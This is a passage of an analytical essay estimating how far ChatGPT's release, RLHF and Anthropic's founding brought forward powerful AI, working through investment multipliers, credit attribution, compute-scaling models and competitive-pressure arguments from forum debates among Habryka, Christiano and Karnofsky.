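Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building powerful AI. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens powerful AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at building it, though he was very unsure of this.

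The multiplier depends on how much of the existing investment already goes to such research. Suppose the share is a tenth. If a research dollar counts as 1 and any other dollar as 0.1, the average dollar counts as

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A dollar spent entirely on research is then 5.3 times as effective as the average dollar, and one split evenly between research and applications is 2.9 times as effective. Habryka's figure of three to five times is therefore right only if at least half of ChatGPT's extra money went into research on powerful AI. If a quarter of all AI investment was already going into that research, a dollar spent entirely on it would be only about three times as effective as the average.

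A low share is plausible for 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that, even recently, most of the world's AI computing power probably did not go to the leading laboratories. But much of the money that followed ChatGPT also paid for applications, and Habryka gave no evidence about how investors divided it.

The multiplier also can't fully explain Habryka's estimate. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, but Habryka estimated 8 to 16. His other two reasons were that the extra money would attract more money, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. That small chance raises the average even if the most likely effect is modest.

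Competitors' reactions could enlarge the effect considerably. Suppose each extra dollar leads rivals to spend another r dollars, and they react to each other's spending in the same way. An initial increase of x then becomes

x / (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, an increase of 2 to 5 percent becomes 4 to 10 percent. With investment growing by 70 percent a year, that saves four to nine weeks. Nobody has measured r for Google and Microsoft, and it may have been close to zero if both companies were about to spend the money anyway.

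Habryka was also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the field. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing laboratories, and thought governments would find it harder to regulate AI if both were committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and thought sudden breakthroughs might frighten the public into demanding regulation. If so, the release of ChatGPT could slow AI later and offset some of the early speed-up.

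A few days after giving his estimate in weeks, Habryka read that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history and raised his estimate of its impact by half. He didn't restate the result in weeks, but the same increase would turn 8 to 16 weeks into 12 to 24.

### Why the credit doesn't add up

Christiano also objected to the way Habryka assigned credit. He wrote that the shares credited to different influences should add up to 100 percent of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%". If each of the other influences deserved as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, together they would explain far more investment than there was. His examples included OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, and the unexpected effectiveness of the Transformer.

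Habryka tried to show that his figure passed this test. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year and that about half of that variation depends on how well products do. With total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, product performance would account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought that share was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years.

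Christiano then corrected his own rule in Habryka's favour. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for independent causes it is the variances that add up, not the effects themselves. He gave the example of 100 causes that each typically move investment up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, their combined effect has a typical size of

√(100 × 10²) = 100.

All hundred claims of a $10 billion effect could be true even though investment typically varies by only $100 billion, a tenth of the $1,000 billion that adding the separate effects would give.

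Habryka agreed that he had been doing the calculation slightly wrong. Correcting it makes his claim look more modest. If investment typically varies by 50 percent, or $100 billion to $250 billion, and products cause half of the variance, their combined effect is typically $71 billion to $177 billion. An effect of $10 billion then accounts for 0.3 to 2 percent of the variance from products, far less than the 8 to 20 percent he had been defending.

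But the causes of AI investment aren't independent. The commenter who described two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone, applied the same reasoning to AI. Google might have spent an extra $10 billion only because OpenAI had shown that RLHF worked and Google's own leaders were willing to respond. If both were necessary, each gets credit for the full $10 billion, and the total credit is 200 percent of the spending.

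Credits can also add up to less than 100 percent. Suppose ChatGPT and GPT-4 would each have been enough to convince investors that language models were worth funding. Removing only ChatGPT makes little difference because GPT-4 came out three and a half months later, and removing only GPT-4 makes little difference because ChatGPT had already convinced them. Removing both might have delayed the investment by a year or more, even though neither gets much credit alone.

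The total therefore can't show whether $10 billion is too much to attribute to ChatGPT. Christiano's point that GPT-4 would soon have had a similar effect is a stronger objection, because it concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Dividing the credit among everyone who was necessary, so that each of two co-founders gets half, makes the shares add up. But half the credit doesn't mean that the company would have been half as large without one of them. Estimating how much later powerful AI would arrive without some piece of work requires that work's full counterfactual effect, and such effects don't always sum. Habryka's figures, for example, imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, but that can't be added to an estimate for GPT-3, because ChatGPT needed both.

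### What investors did after ChatGPT

Later figures make it possible to check some of these guesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives worldwide corporate investment in AI, which includes acquisitions, share offerings and private funding of AI companies. That total leaves out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, so the last column of the table adds a series from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. All figures are in billions of dollars.

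| Year | Corporate AI investment | Private funding alone | Large data-centre companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 253 | 113 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253 | 151 | 241 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 | 416 |
| 2026 | – | – | 777 |

Vanguard doesn't name the companies, and its 2026 figure may be partly a forecast. Its 2025 figure matches the $416 billion that Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies spend most of this money on data centres, but Amazon also spends some on its retail business.

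Habryka guessed that start-ups and other new organisations would receive about $100 billion in 2023, and private funding came to $104 billion. The upper end of his range for the large companies, $100 billion to $400 billion, looks high, since Vanguard puts all their capital spending at $154 billion. Vanguard's figure excludes researchers' salaries but includes equipment unrelated to AI.

Private funding and capital spending together come to $258 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion is about 4 percent of that. If the large companies put only $50 billion into AI, as the sceptical commenter guessed, the total falls to $154 billion and ChatGPT's share rises to 6.5 percent. With investment growing at 70 percent a year, increases of this size save about four to six weeks. Correcting the total therefore raises Christiano's estimate somewhat, but it remains below Habryka's.

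Habryka's guess that investment varies by about 50 percent a year was also close. Corporate investment fell by 30 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023, then rose by 26 percent in 2024 and 130 percent in 2025. These changes average 52 percent in size, though the 2025 rise accounts for most of that.

The increase he expected is harder to find. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, all three series fell. Investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT, and some evidence suggests that investors turned to AI while abandoning other investments. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice of a shrinking startup funding* (2023) cites figures from the start-up funding tracker Crunchbase showing that AI's share of American venture capital more than doubled in 2023.

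A rising share can exaggerate how much new money AI received. Carta found that among start-ups using its services, AI's share of Series A funding (an early round of investment) rose from 10 percent in late 2022 to 27 percent in early 2023. AI companies raised 58 percent more than in the previous quarter, but other companies raised 54 percent less. If the others had raised as much as before, AI's share would have reached only 14 percent.

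Investment rose sharply in 2024, and $10 billion was soon small by comparison. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In Vanguard's series, capital spending grew by about 17 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate, the companies would have spent about $634 billion from 2024 to 2026, but the actual and expected total is $1,434 billion, or $800 billion more. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of that difference, it added $40 billion, four times Habryka's figure of $10 billion.

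But there is no good way to determine ChatGPT's share. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) looks for a change after November 2022 in four analyses of annual data. In three of them, the trends already differed before ChatGPT's release, so later differences can't be attributed to it. The fourth, on employment growth, finds no change after the release. Annual figures also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which followed within four months. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom by itself, most of the $800 billion would have come anyway, a little later.

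### How much time computing power buys

Even a correct figure for the extra money is little help in estimating the time gained unless money sets the pace of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the best support for the idea that it does. The paper studies the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

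In their model, task length depends on the computing power used for training and on the quality of the algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need computing power. Task length and computing power had both been growing at steady rates, and from this they derive that the two rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of computing power eventually halves that of task length.

This supports the formula for converting investment into time. If task length is proportional to computing power raised to the power c, raising computing power by a fraction x multiplies task length by (1 + x)^c, and a year of ordinary growth at rate g multiplies it by (1 + g)^c. The time saved, in years, is then ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g), because c cancels. On this model there is also no reason to halve the result to allow for better algorithms, because the extra money pays for those too.

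Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the computing power changes. A single slope on a logarithmic scale explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in task length, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently developers had trained each model. But the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

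MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* independently supports the link between computing power and better algorithms. It finds that most of the gains in training efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that help more as models get bigger. Algorithmic progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore result largely from spending more on computing power.

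Whitfill and colleagues model what happens if OpenAI's computing power grows as the company has projected, with growth slowing from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. The delays are this long because the gap in computing power widens every year. Habryka and Christiano were discussing an increase of a few percent that stays the same size, which moves the schedule by weeks.

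The delay also depends on when growth slows. With one set of assumptions, the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts that coding will be fully automated in 2030. If computing power stops growing at the start of 2027, the forecast moves to 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the forecast moves only to March 2031, because by 2029 the companies in the model already have most of the computing power they need.

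Neither model covers every way that progress could continue. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software without more computing power. If that happens, money would matter less shortly before powerful AI arrives, and the few weeks saved in 2023 by the investment ChatGPT attracted could shrink.

If investment slows before powerful AI arrives, the same increase could save more time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to get a project running, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Vanguard forecasts that capital spending will grow only from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, or about 3 percent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a saving of eight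 months for a 2 percent increase and 20 months for a 5 percent increase. These results are far too high, because better chips and algorithms would continue to bring progress even if spending stayed flat. But they show that the estimates of a few weeks depend on investment continuing to grow quickly until powerful AI arrives.

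## Anthropic's existence and competitive pressure

Anthropic's founders may have continued to speed up the arrival of powerful AI after they left OpenAI, just by giving their old company a rival. A company usually has reasons to delay releasing a finished model. Its staff can use the time to look for security holes and other faults, and even executives who don't worry about catastrophe want to avoid the embarrassment of a broken launch. But waiting is riskier when a credible rival might release something similar first.

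In response to ChatGPT, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times. Competitors may also add features to match each other, and one company's success makes it easier for the others to raise money. In the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, managing director Sarah Myers West calls this a race to the bottom, in which companies release products before anyone fully understands how they behave.

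Competitive pressure affects releases before it affects research. If Google cuts a month from its reviews, the public gets the product a month sooner, even though the research went no faster. If a company releases ten models in a row, each a month earlier than it otherwise would have, it ends up a month ahead, not ten months. The lead grows only if an early release speeds up work on the next model, for example by bringing in money or helping the company learn what users want.

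### The estimate of three to five months

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) described several ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, including a successful AI company that takes unusual care. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

A commenter replied that such a company makes the race worse, citing Anthropic as the example. The commenter guessed that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had caused, or would soon cause, two significant new features and three to five months of acceleration towards powerful AI. The commenter called these figures vague but expected the acceleration to compound as AI began to speed up its own development.

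In the commenter's view, no other company had released anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by mid-2023, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have waited longer after ChatGPT before releasing GPT-4, and then longer before adding plugins, which connect the model to other services, and the code interpreter, which lets it run programs. Anthropic had also enabled its model, Claude, to take in about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the commenter thought OpenAI would need something very impressive in response.

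However, the features contribute little to the total of three to five months. Most of it comes from assuming that OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. Reporting from inside OpenAI allows a partial check of that assumption.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes the decision to release ChatGPT, citing anonymous sources with knowledge of OpenAI. OpenAI had spent 2022 working towards GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks instead. The staff updated an unreleased chatbot that OpenAI had already built on an improved GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

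Some executives feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that users' reactions to an old model would help improve the new one, a reason that would have applied without any rivals but doesn't explain the two-week deadline.

If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public would have had a chatbot at some point between the start of January and 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). Releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 therefore brought a public chatbot forward by between 32 and 104 days, or roughly one to three and a half months.

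GPT-4 doesn't seem to have come out ahead of schedule, since it was planned for early 2023 and released in mid-March. ChatGPT's success might have sped up the release a little, or delayed it, because the chatbot's users were already exhausting OpenAI's processing power. The commenter could reply that OpenAI had already hurried its plan for early 2023 because of pressure from Anthropic all year. That is possible, but the account of the November decision doesn't support it.

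So if Anthropic alone caused the change of plan, it brought ChatGPT forward by up to three and a half months and GPT-4 by little or nothing. The ChatGPT estimate reaches the lower part of the commenter's range, but it applies only to a product's release date. Karnofsky objected that going from a product's release to the arrival of powerful AI is a big leap.

Anthropic also may not have been the rival that OpenAI feared. The New York Times article refers to "rival companies" without naming them. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an excerpt from an article on ChatGPT's third anniversary, mentions one unnamed competitor that Sam Altman hoped to beat to market. Google had LaMDA, and Meta had just released two language models, although one flopped and Meta withdrew the other after three days.

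Anthropic's work is still a strong candidate explanation for why OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Anthropic had a working chatbot, and people in the field believed that OpenAI employees had heard how good it was. One forum participant's leading hypothesis was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but the participant gave this a probability of only about 30 percent.

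Multiplying the time saved by that probability gives an expected acceleration of ten days to a month. A probability of 50% would give two to seven weeks. Both ranges are averages over two possibilities. Either Anthropic caused OpenAI to hurry and brought the date forward by one to three and a half months, or OpenAI would have hurried anyway and Anthropic had no effect on the date.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

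Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, and Amodei cites the decision not to release it then as evidence of restraint. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race. He calls the decision "very commercially expensive" in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

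The story is flattering to Amodei, but Anthropic probably did make a real sacrifice, because it gave up the chance to be first with a product that made its competitor famous. Three researchers, including Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, discussed the delay in a 2023 paper on costly signals. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the paper, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. The researchers argue that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid frantic corner-cutting.

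Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by at most about eleven weeks, less than the six months by which it delayed Claude. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, so a release six months earlier would have come in mid-September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back no longer kept chatbots from the public.

The table compares this with the pressure Anthropic may have put on OpenAI. The comparison assumes that Anthropic was the rival OpenAI feared and that the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT.

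| Anthropic's choice | First popular chatbot | Compared with OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never builds Claude | January to mid-March 2023 | On schedule |
| Builds Claude and holds it back | 30 November 2022 | 1 to 3.5 months early |
| Releases Claude when ready | Mid-September 2022 | 3.5 to 6 months early |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's supporters and critics are both right. The company slowed the race compared with what it could have done, and sped it up compared with a world in which it had never built Claude. The two sides disagree partly because they compare the middle row with different alternatives.

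The last row may overstate what Anthropic gave up. Some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to be a dull product, and few people had been interested in Meta's chatbot. Altman said an average ChatGPT conversation cost a few cents, so the service probably cost millions of dollars a week to run. A young company might have had to limit or charge for a chatbot that OpenAI could afford to give away. If Anthropic had released Claude to only a small group of customers in September, it might not have started a boom, but OpenAI would have had a clearer warning than a rumour.

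Secrecy matters as much as the release date. In the same forum discussion, another participant ranked a laboratory's options by how much they speed up AI. Building nothing speeds it up least, followed by building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, publicising it with demonstrations, and finally releasing it. Anthropic seems to have ended up in the middle of this scale. Someone else pointed out that knowing a thing is possible can be most of what a competitor needs to copy it. This was probably less important for chatbots, since OpenAI already had one, but OpenAI could learn from a rumour about Claude that it had less time than it thought.

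Anthropic's reluctance to lead the race did not last. One person who spoke with Amodei in October 2022 believed afterward that Anthropic would build the most advanced models for its research but release only second-best ones. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reports hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front. Claude still seemed to the commenter to be ahead of the best public model when it came out. The commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

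### How much one more competitor matters

Karnofsky accepted that a careful company adds to the pressure on others, but thought the effect was small in a field with many competitors, which would feel plenty of pressure anyway. The commenter replied that few competitors were close to the frontier. The commenter was also suspicious of the argument that others would have done the same thing, because it tends to ignore indirect effects. For example, a new company can show investors that competing with the leader is possible, and so bring in more companies.

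A simple model shows why the number of close rivals matters so much. Suppose OpenAI has a finished product and would like to wait as long as it can without being beaten. Each of n rivals will be ready at a random time in the next W months. On average, the first of them will be ready after

W / (n + 1) months.

If W is 12, OpenAI can wait six months with one rival and four months with two. It can wait 2.4 months with four rivals and two months with five. A new competitor therefore shortens the wait by two months when OpenAI has one rival, but by only 12 days when it has four. The commenter was describing something like the first case, and Karnofsky something like the second.

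The commenter's description seems more accurate for late 2022. Google had the technology but was afraid to release it, and no start-up apart from Anthropic is known to have worried OpenAI. Karnofsky partly conceded this, writing that in mid-2022 he had been "quite a bit more negative" about careful AI companies because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, he thought one more company would have a much smaller effect. He thought that effect had kept shrinking since, though he remained ambivalent.

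This concession matters because Anthropic raised its first money in 2021, so its founders and first funders made their decision when, by Karnofsky's account, the danger of acceleration was greatest. His later, more relaxed view applies to someone deciding whether to join or support the company after the boom had begun.

Karnofsky is not a neutral judge. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and Dario Amodei's sister. In a footnote to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he wrote that they would still be married if he disagreed sharply with the company's strategy. He also served on OpenAI's board for four years. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 and reports to Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws. He discloses all this readily, and his admission about 2022 is more credible than his reassurances about later years because it goes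 against his interests.

Anthropic could also affect the date through politics. The commenter argued that a company that needs investors and talented staff can't be too outspoken about slowing AI down, so even a careful company ends up resisting rules that would actually slow it. Karnofsky replied that large companies have often supported regulation that slowed their industry, and that a rule that applies to every company need not hurt any of them. If the commenter is right, the effect could be larger than any effect of ChatGPT's release date, because a law can delay powerful AI by years. Neither of them tried to estimate the size of this political effect.

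### What would happen if Anthropic stopped

In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow mainly because Anthropic's own researchers would no longer be contributing to it. He said its competitors would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit.

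He then imagined that everyone who shares his fears about AI stayed away from developing it. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take over the investment and much of the talent. He thought the same withdrawal ten years earlier would have had a much bigger, but still moderate, effect. Safety-minded people had often been the first to notice what AI could do, but he didn't think others were far behind.

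Wiblin suggested a reason why Anthropic's founding could have had a large effect on timelines even if its disappearance today would have a small one. In 2019 the leading laboratories were OpenAI and DeepMind, and the heads of both were anxious about what they were building. If one had slowed down, the other might have followed. By 2025 the race also included several companies whose leaders would not slow down whatever Anthropic did. Karnofsky broadly agreed.

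An undated forum comment, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, reaches the same conclusion from a more critical position. The commenter thinks that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines", and is still angry about it. But the commenter thinks Anthropic now shortens timelines only a little, mostly by putting pressure on OpenAI, which has only two or three real competitors. The commenter worries more that Anthropic's open pursuit of AI that improves itself will draw more companies and governments into the race.

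Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) before joining Anthropic in November 2025. He says that the company's researchers "played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past" and gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. He thinks the good that Anthropic can do as a leading developer outweighs its marginal contribution to racing and shorter timelines, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic. Although he was about to work there, he is critical of the company and thinks it has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction.

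None of these three people puts a number on the effect. They also made their judgments before it was clear how strong Anthropic would become. Wiblin called it one of "maybe five top players" in 2025. By late 2026 it was one of three leading developers, with OpenAI and Google, so its absence should make more difference than it would have among five.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much more. Suppose Anthropic supplies a third of the effort that determines how fast AI advances, and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of total effort, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns. If Anthropic stopped and all its resources disappeared, the speed would fall to

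√(2/3) = 0.82

of its former level. Each year of progress would then take almost 12 weeks longer. But if competitors took over four-fifths of Anthropic's staff, chips and funding, each year of progress would take only 13 days longer.

The total therefore depends on how far away powerful AI is. If it is a year away, stopping Anthropic would delay it by two to twelve weeks, and if it is three years away, by five weeks to eight months. One third is probably too large a share, because other companies, including Chinese ones, also contribute to progress, so the true effect is more likely in the lower half of each range.

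Without Anthropic, competitors would almost certainly take its chips, which are scarce. Its staff's choices are harder to predict, and Carlsmith points out in a footnote that any picture of a world without Anthropic has to include what they would be doing instead. Some joined because they trusted its approach to safety and might refuse to work on capabilities elsewhere. Karnofsky expects the loss of such people to be the main cause of any slowdown.

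Any estimate of the effect of Anthropic's creation also depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. If they had stayed at OpenAI in 2021, the team that built GPT-3 would have remained together, and GPT-4 might have come out sooner. Instead they spent much of the next two years building a second set of models, duplicating some of OpenAI's work. Their departure may have slowed AI until late 2022 and sped it up afterwards. If they had left AI altogether, OpenAI would have lost them without gaining a competitor, and progress would have been slower throughout. The estimate of three to five months has no stated baseline, so it could be relative to either alternative.

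Anthropic also still puts pressure on its competitors. When it released its proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, OpenAI released its own the same day. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's only close competitor would be Google. The model of waiting companies suggests that OpenAI could then hold a finished model for about two weeks longer, if rivals are now at most three months behind. That delay would affect the public more than the researchers, because the leading companies already use their unreleased models in their own work.

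## From an earlier product to an earlier arrival of powerful AI

Most estimates of acceleration stop at a product or a published result. Turning one of them into an estimate for powerful AI requires the pass-through, p. If a result arrives N months early, it brings powerful AI forward by

pN months.

A simple model shows what different values of p would mean. Suppose AI advances at speed 1 without the result and at speed 1 + s with it. If the result comes N months early, the field spends those N months at the higher speed instead of the lower one. The extra progress would otherwise have taken sN / (1 + s) months at the higher speed, so

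p = s / (1 + s).

So p is the share of the field's speed that depends on having the result. The table applies this to Ben Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months.

| Pass-through | Six months early becomes | Effect of the result on the field's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 days | 11 percent faster |
| 0.5 | 3 months | Twice as fast |
| 1 | 6 months | No progress without it |

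Even a p of 0.5 is a strong claim, because it implies that GPT-3, together with the money and people it attracted, doubled the speed of all progress towards powerful AI. Someone who thinks that large language models are the only practical route could still defend a high p, because on that view most other AI research in 2020 was not bringing powerful AI closer.

### Is the product's head start a lower bound?

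The critic who had estimated that Anthropic's existence brought powerful AI forward by three to five months argued with Holden Karnofsky about how much an earlier product hastens powerful AI. Karnofsky thought other technological breakthroughs showed fairly clearly that such estimates are weak, since the timing of a particular product would often have made little difference to those breakthroughs. The critic agreed that it was a leap from a product to powerful AI, but thought that a product released N months earlier would, if anything, bring powerful AI forward by more than N months. An early product brings in talent and investment sooner, increases demand for computing power and lets AI start speeding up AI research sooner, and the critic expected these effects to compound. The critic also thought ChatGPT was an unusual product because it had transformed both OpenAI and the industry.

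In his reply, Karnofsky considered only ChatGPT's release date and assumed that OpenAI would still have developed the underlying technology and released GPT-4 on the same date. He argued that research and scaling would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. He expected most of the important work to come from companies that were already active, and they had enough money to work at close to full speed for the few months until GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. Other products, such as the image generator Midjourney, were also attracting investors.

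He also didn't see how compounding could turn a three-month speedup into a longer one. Releases and demonstrations that excite investors and recruits were almost certain to happen at some point before powerful AI. If they all happened three months earlier, their consequences would also come three months earlier, but not obviously any earlier than that.

The simple model supports him. Suppose the field moves faster the further AI has advanced, and the product makes every stage 25 percent faster. Having the product three months early then saves 18 days, the same as without this feedback. The feedback occurs whether the product is early or late, and an early product only makes it start sooner.

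N is a lower bound only if the early product causes something that a later one would not. It might draw in a company that would otherwise never have entered the field. It might also matter if funding were about to become scarce, since a laboratory with a convincing product three months before a financial crash could keep its investors, while one whose product came three months too late might be set back by years. Both are possible, but the critic didn't argue for anything so specific.

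Delaying one product may also have little effect on the rest of a company's work, because staff can move resources elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 percent in a week, but that increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The replacement work may have been less valuable than the work on Astra.

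### What investors respond to

Karnofsky described two ways in which ChatGPT might have affected investment. They imply very different values of p.

Perhaps ChatGPT created as much excitement as investors and recruits could act on, and after that only time limited how fast they could enter the field. Releasing it N months early would then bring the whole inflow forward by N months, and p would be the share of progress that these newcomers contribute when powerful AI is close. If they contribute half, p is 0.5, and the 104 days by which OpenAI may have brought a public chatbot forward would make powerful AI arrive 52 days earlier.

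Alternatively, investment might depend on the most capable AI that people can see. ChatGPT's release would then have affected investment only until GPT-4 came out, at most 104 days later. If the extra money and attention made the field 5 percent faster during that time, powerful AI would come about five days sooner, which gives a p of about 0.05. The 5 percent figure is generous, given how long it takes to hire people and build data centres.

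But if investors respond to capability, building a better model early brings investment forward much more than releasing a chatbot early. So this argument can excuse the timing of ChatGPT's release without excusing the work on GPT-3. Karnofsky limited his claim to the release.

He guessed the truth is somewhere between the two. Investors care about revenue, which depends on both what the models can do and how long companies have had to sell them. Investment fell in 2023 and then rose steeply. That could be because the money needed time to arrive or because investors were waiting for better models, so the investment figures don't show which explanation is right.

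A p of between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for ChatGPT's release. Multiplying 104 days by p gives 10 to 31 days, close to Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both ranges are guesses.

Karnofsky suggested that p might be lower because policymakers would have started paying attention later if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. He thought regulation might depend more than research does on how long ago the publicity began. If regulation eventually slows the field by a tenth, getting it N months sooner reduces p by about 0.1. If p were otherwise only 0.05, an early release would have delayed powerful AI slightly.

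### Whether the world would have caught up

A delay can also shrink later because of the overhang Christiano describes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The longer people underestimate the models, the more surprised they are when they learn what the models can do, and the more reason they have to invest quickly.

Spending can also catch up, because companies that increase their AI spending slowly at first start from a lower level and can increase it faster later. Christiano thinks the world would be significantly better off if the training runs that produce powerful AI cost $10 billion than if they cost $1 billion. After a $1 billion run, a company with $10 billion could move almost immediately to ten times the computation. At the growth rate of Cottier's main trend, that increase would normally take 15 months, during which researchers could study the models in between. After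 a $10 billion run, the same step would cost $100 billion, which very few companies could raise quickly.

Christiano expects these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. If the benefits are proportional to the time gained, this implies a p below 0.5 for RLHF. But his claim is about benefits rather than time, and in his view slowing down could delay powerful AI by the full N months and still do little good if progress were more abrupt when it resumed and researchers had less time with the most informative models.

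Christiano had discussed the hardware version of this argument in 2022. In OpenAI's early days, people there often argued that if AI developed slowly, developers would later have so much hardware that they could scale up explosively. In hindsight, he thought this effect was real, and he guessed that it mattered more than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. But he also thought that acceleration had other, larger downsides.

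If Remmelt Ellen is right that chip production depended on OpenAI's demand, chips would not have accumulated without it. If large language models had been discovered a year later, developers would then have had fewer chips and could not have caught up simply by spending more.

How much this matters depends on how fast chip production would have grown anyway. Suppose the computing power of new AI chips grows by a fraction g₁ a year when AI companies are buying heavily and by g₀ when they are not. If heavy buying starts a year late, production falls behind by

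1 − ln(1 + g₀) / ln(1 + g₁) years.

Epoch AI estimates that chip production has grown by about 150 percent a year since 2024. If production would otherwise have grown by 40 percent a year, a year's delay in demand would put it 7.6 months behind. If it would have grown by 100 percent, the delay would put it 2.9 months behind. When computing power sets the pace of progress, these correspond to a p of 0.63 and 0.24. The 40 and 100 percent rates are only illustrations, since nobody can observe chip production without the AI boom.

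A commenter on Christiano's essay suspected that cryptocurrency had been the main use of graphics chips, the kind used to train AI, for several years before 2023, but thought that AI had by then become the main reason to expect further growth. If that is right, Christiano's argument fits the period before ChatGPT, when chip makers had other customers and AI developers could have taken a larger share of their output, while Ellen's fits the boom that followed. Delaying GPT-3 would have reduced the field's chip supply only slightly unless it also delayed the boom, which would have reduced the supply a lot.

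### AI that speeds up AI research

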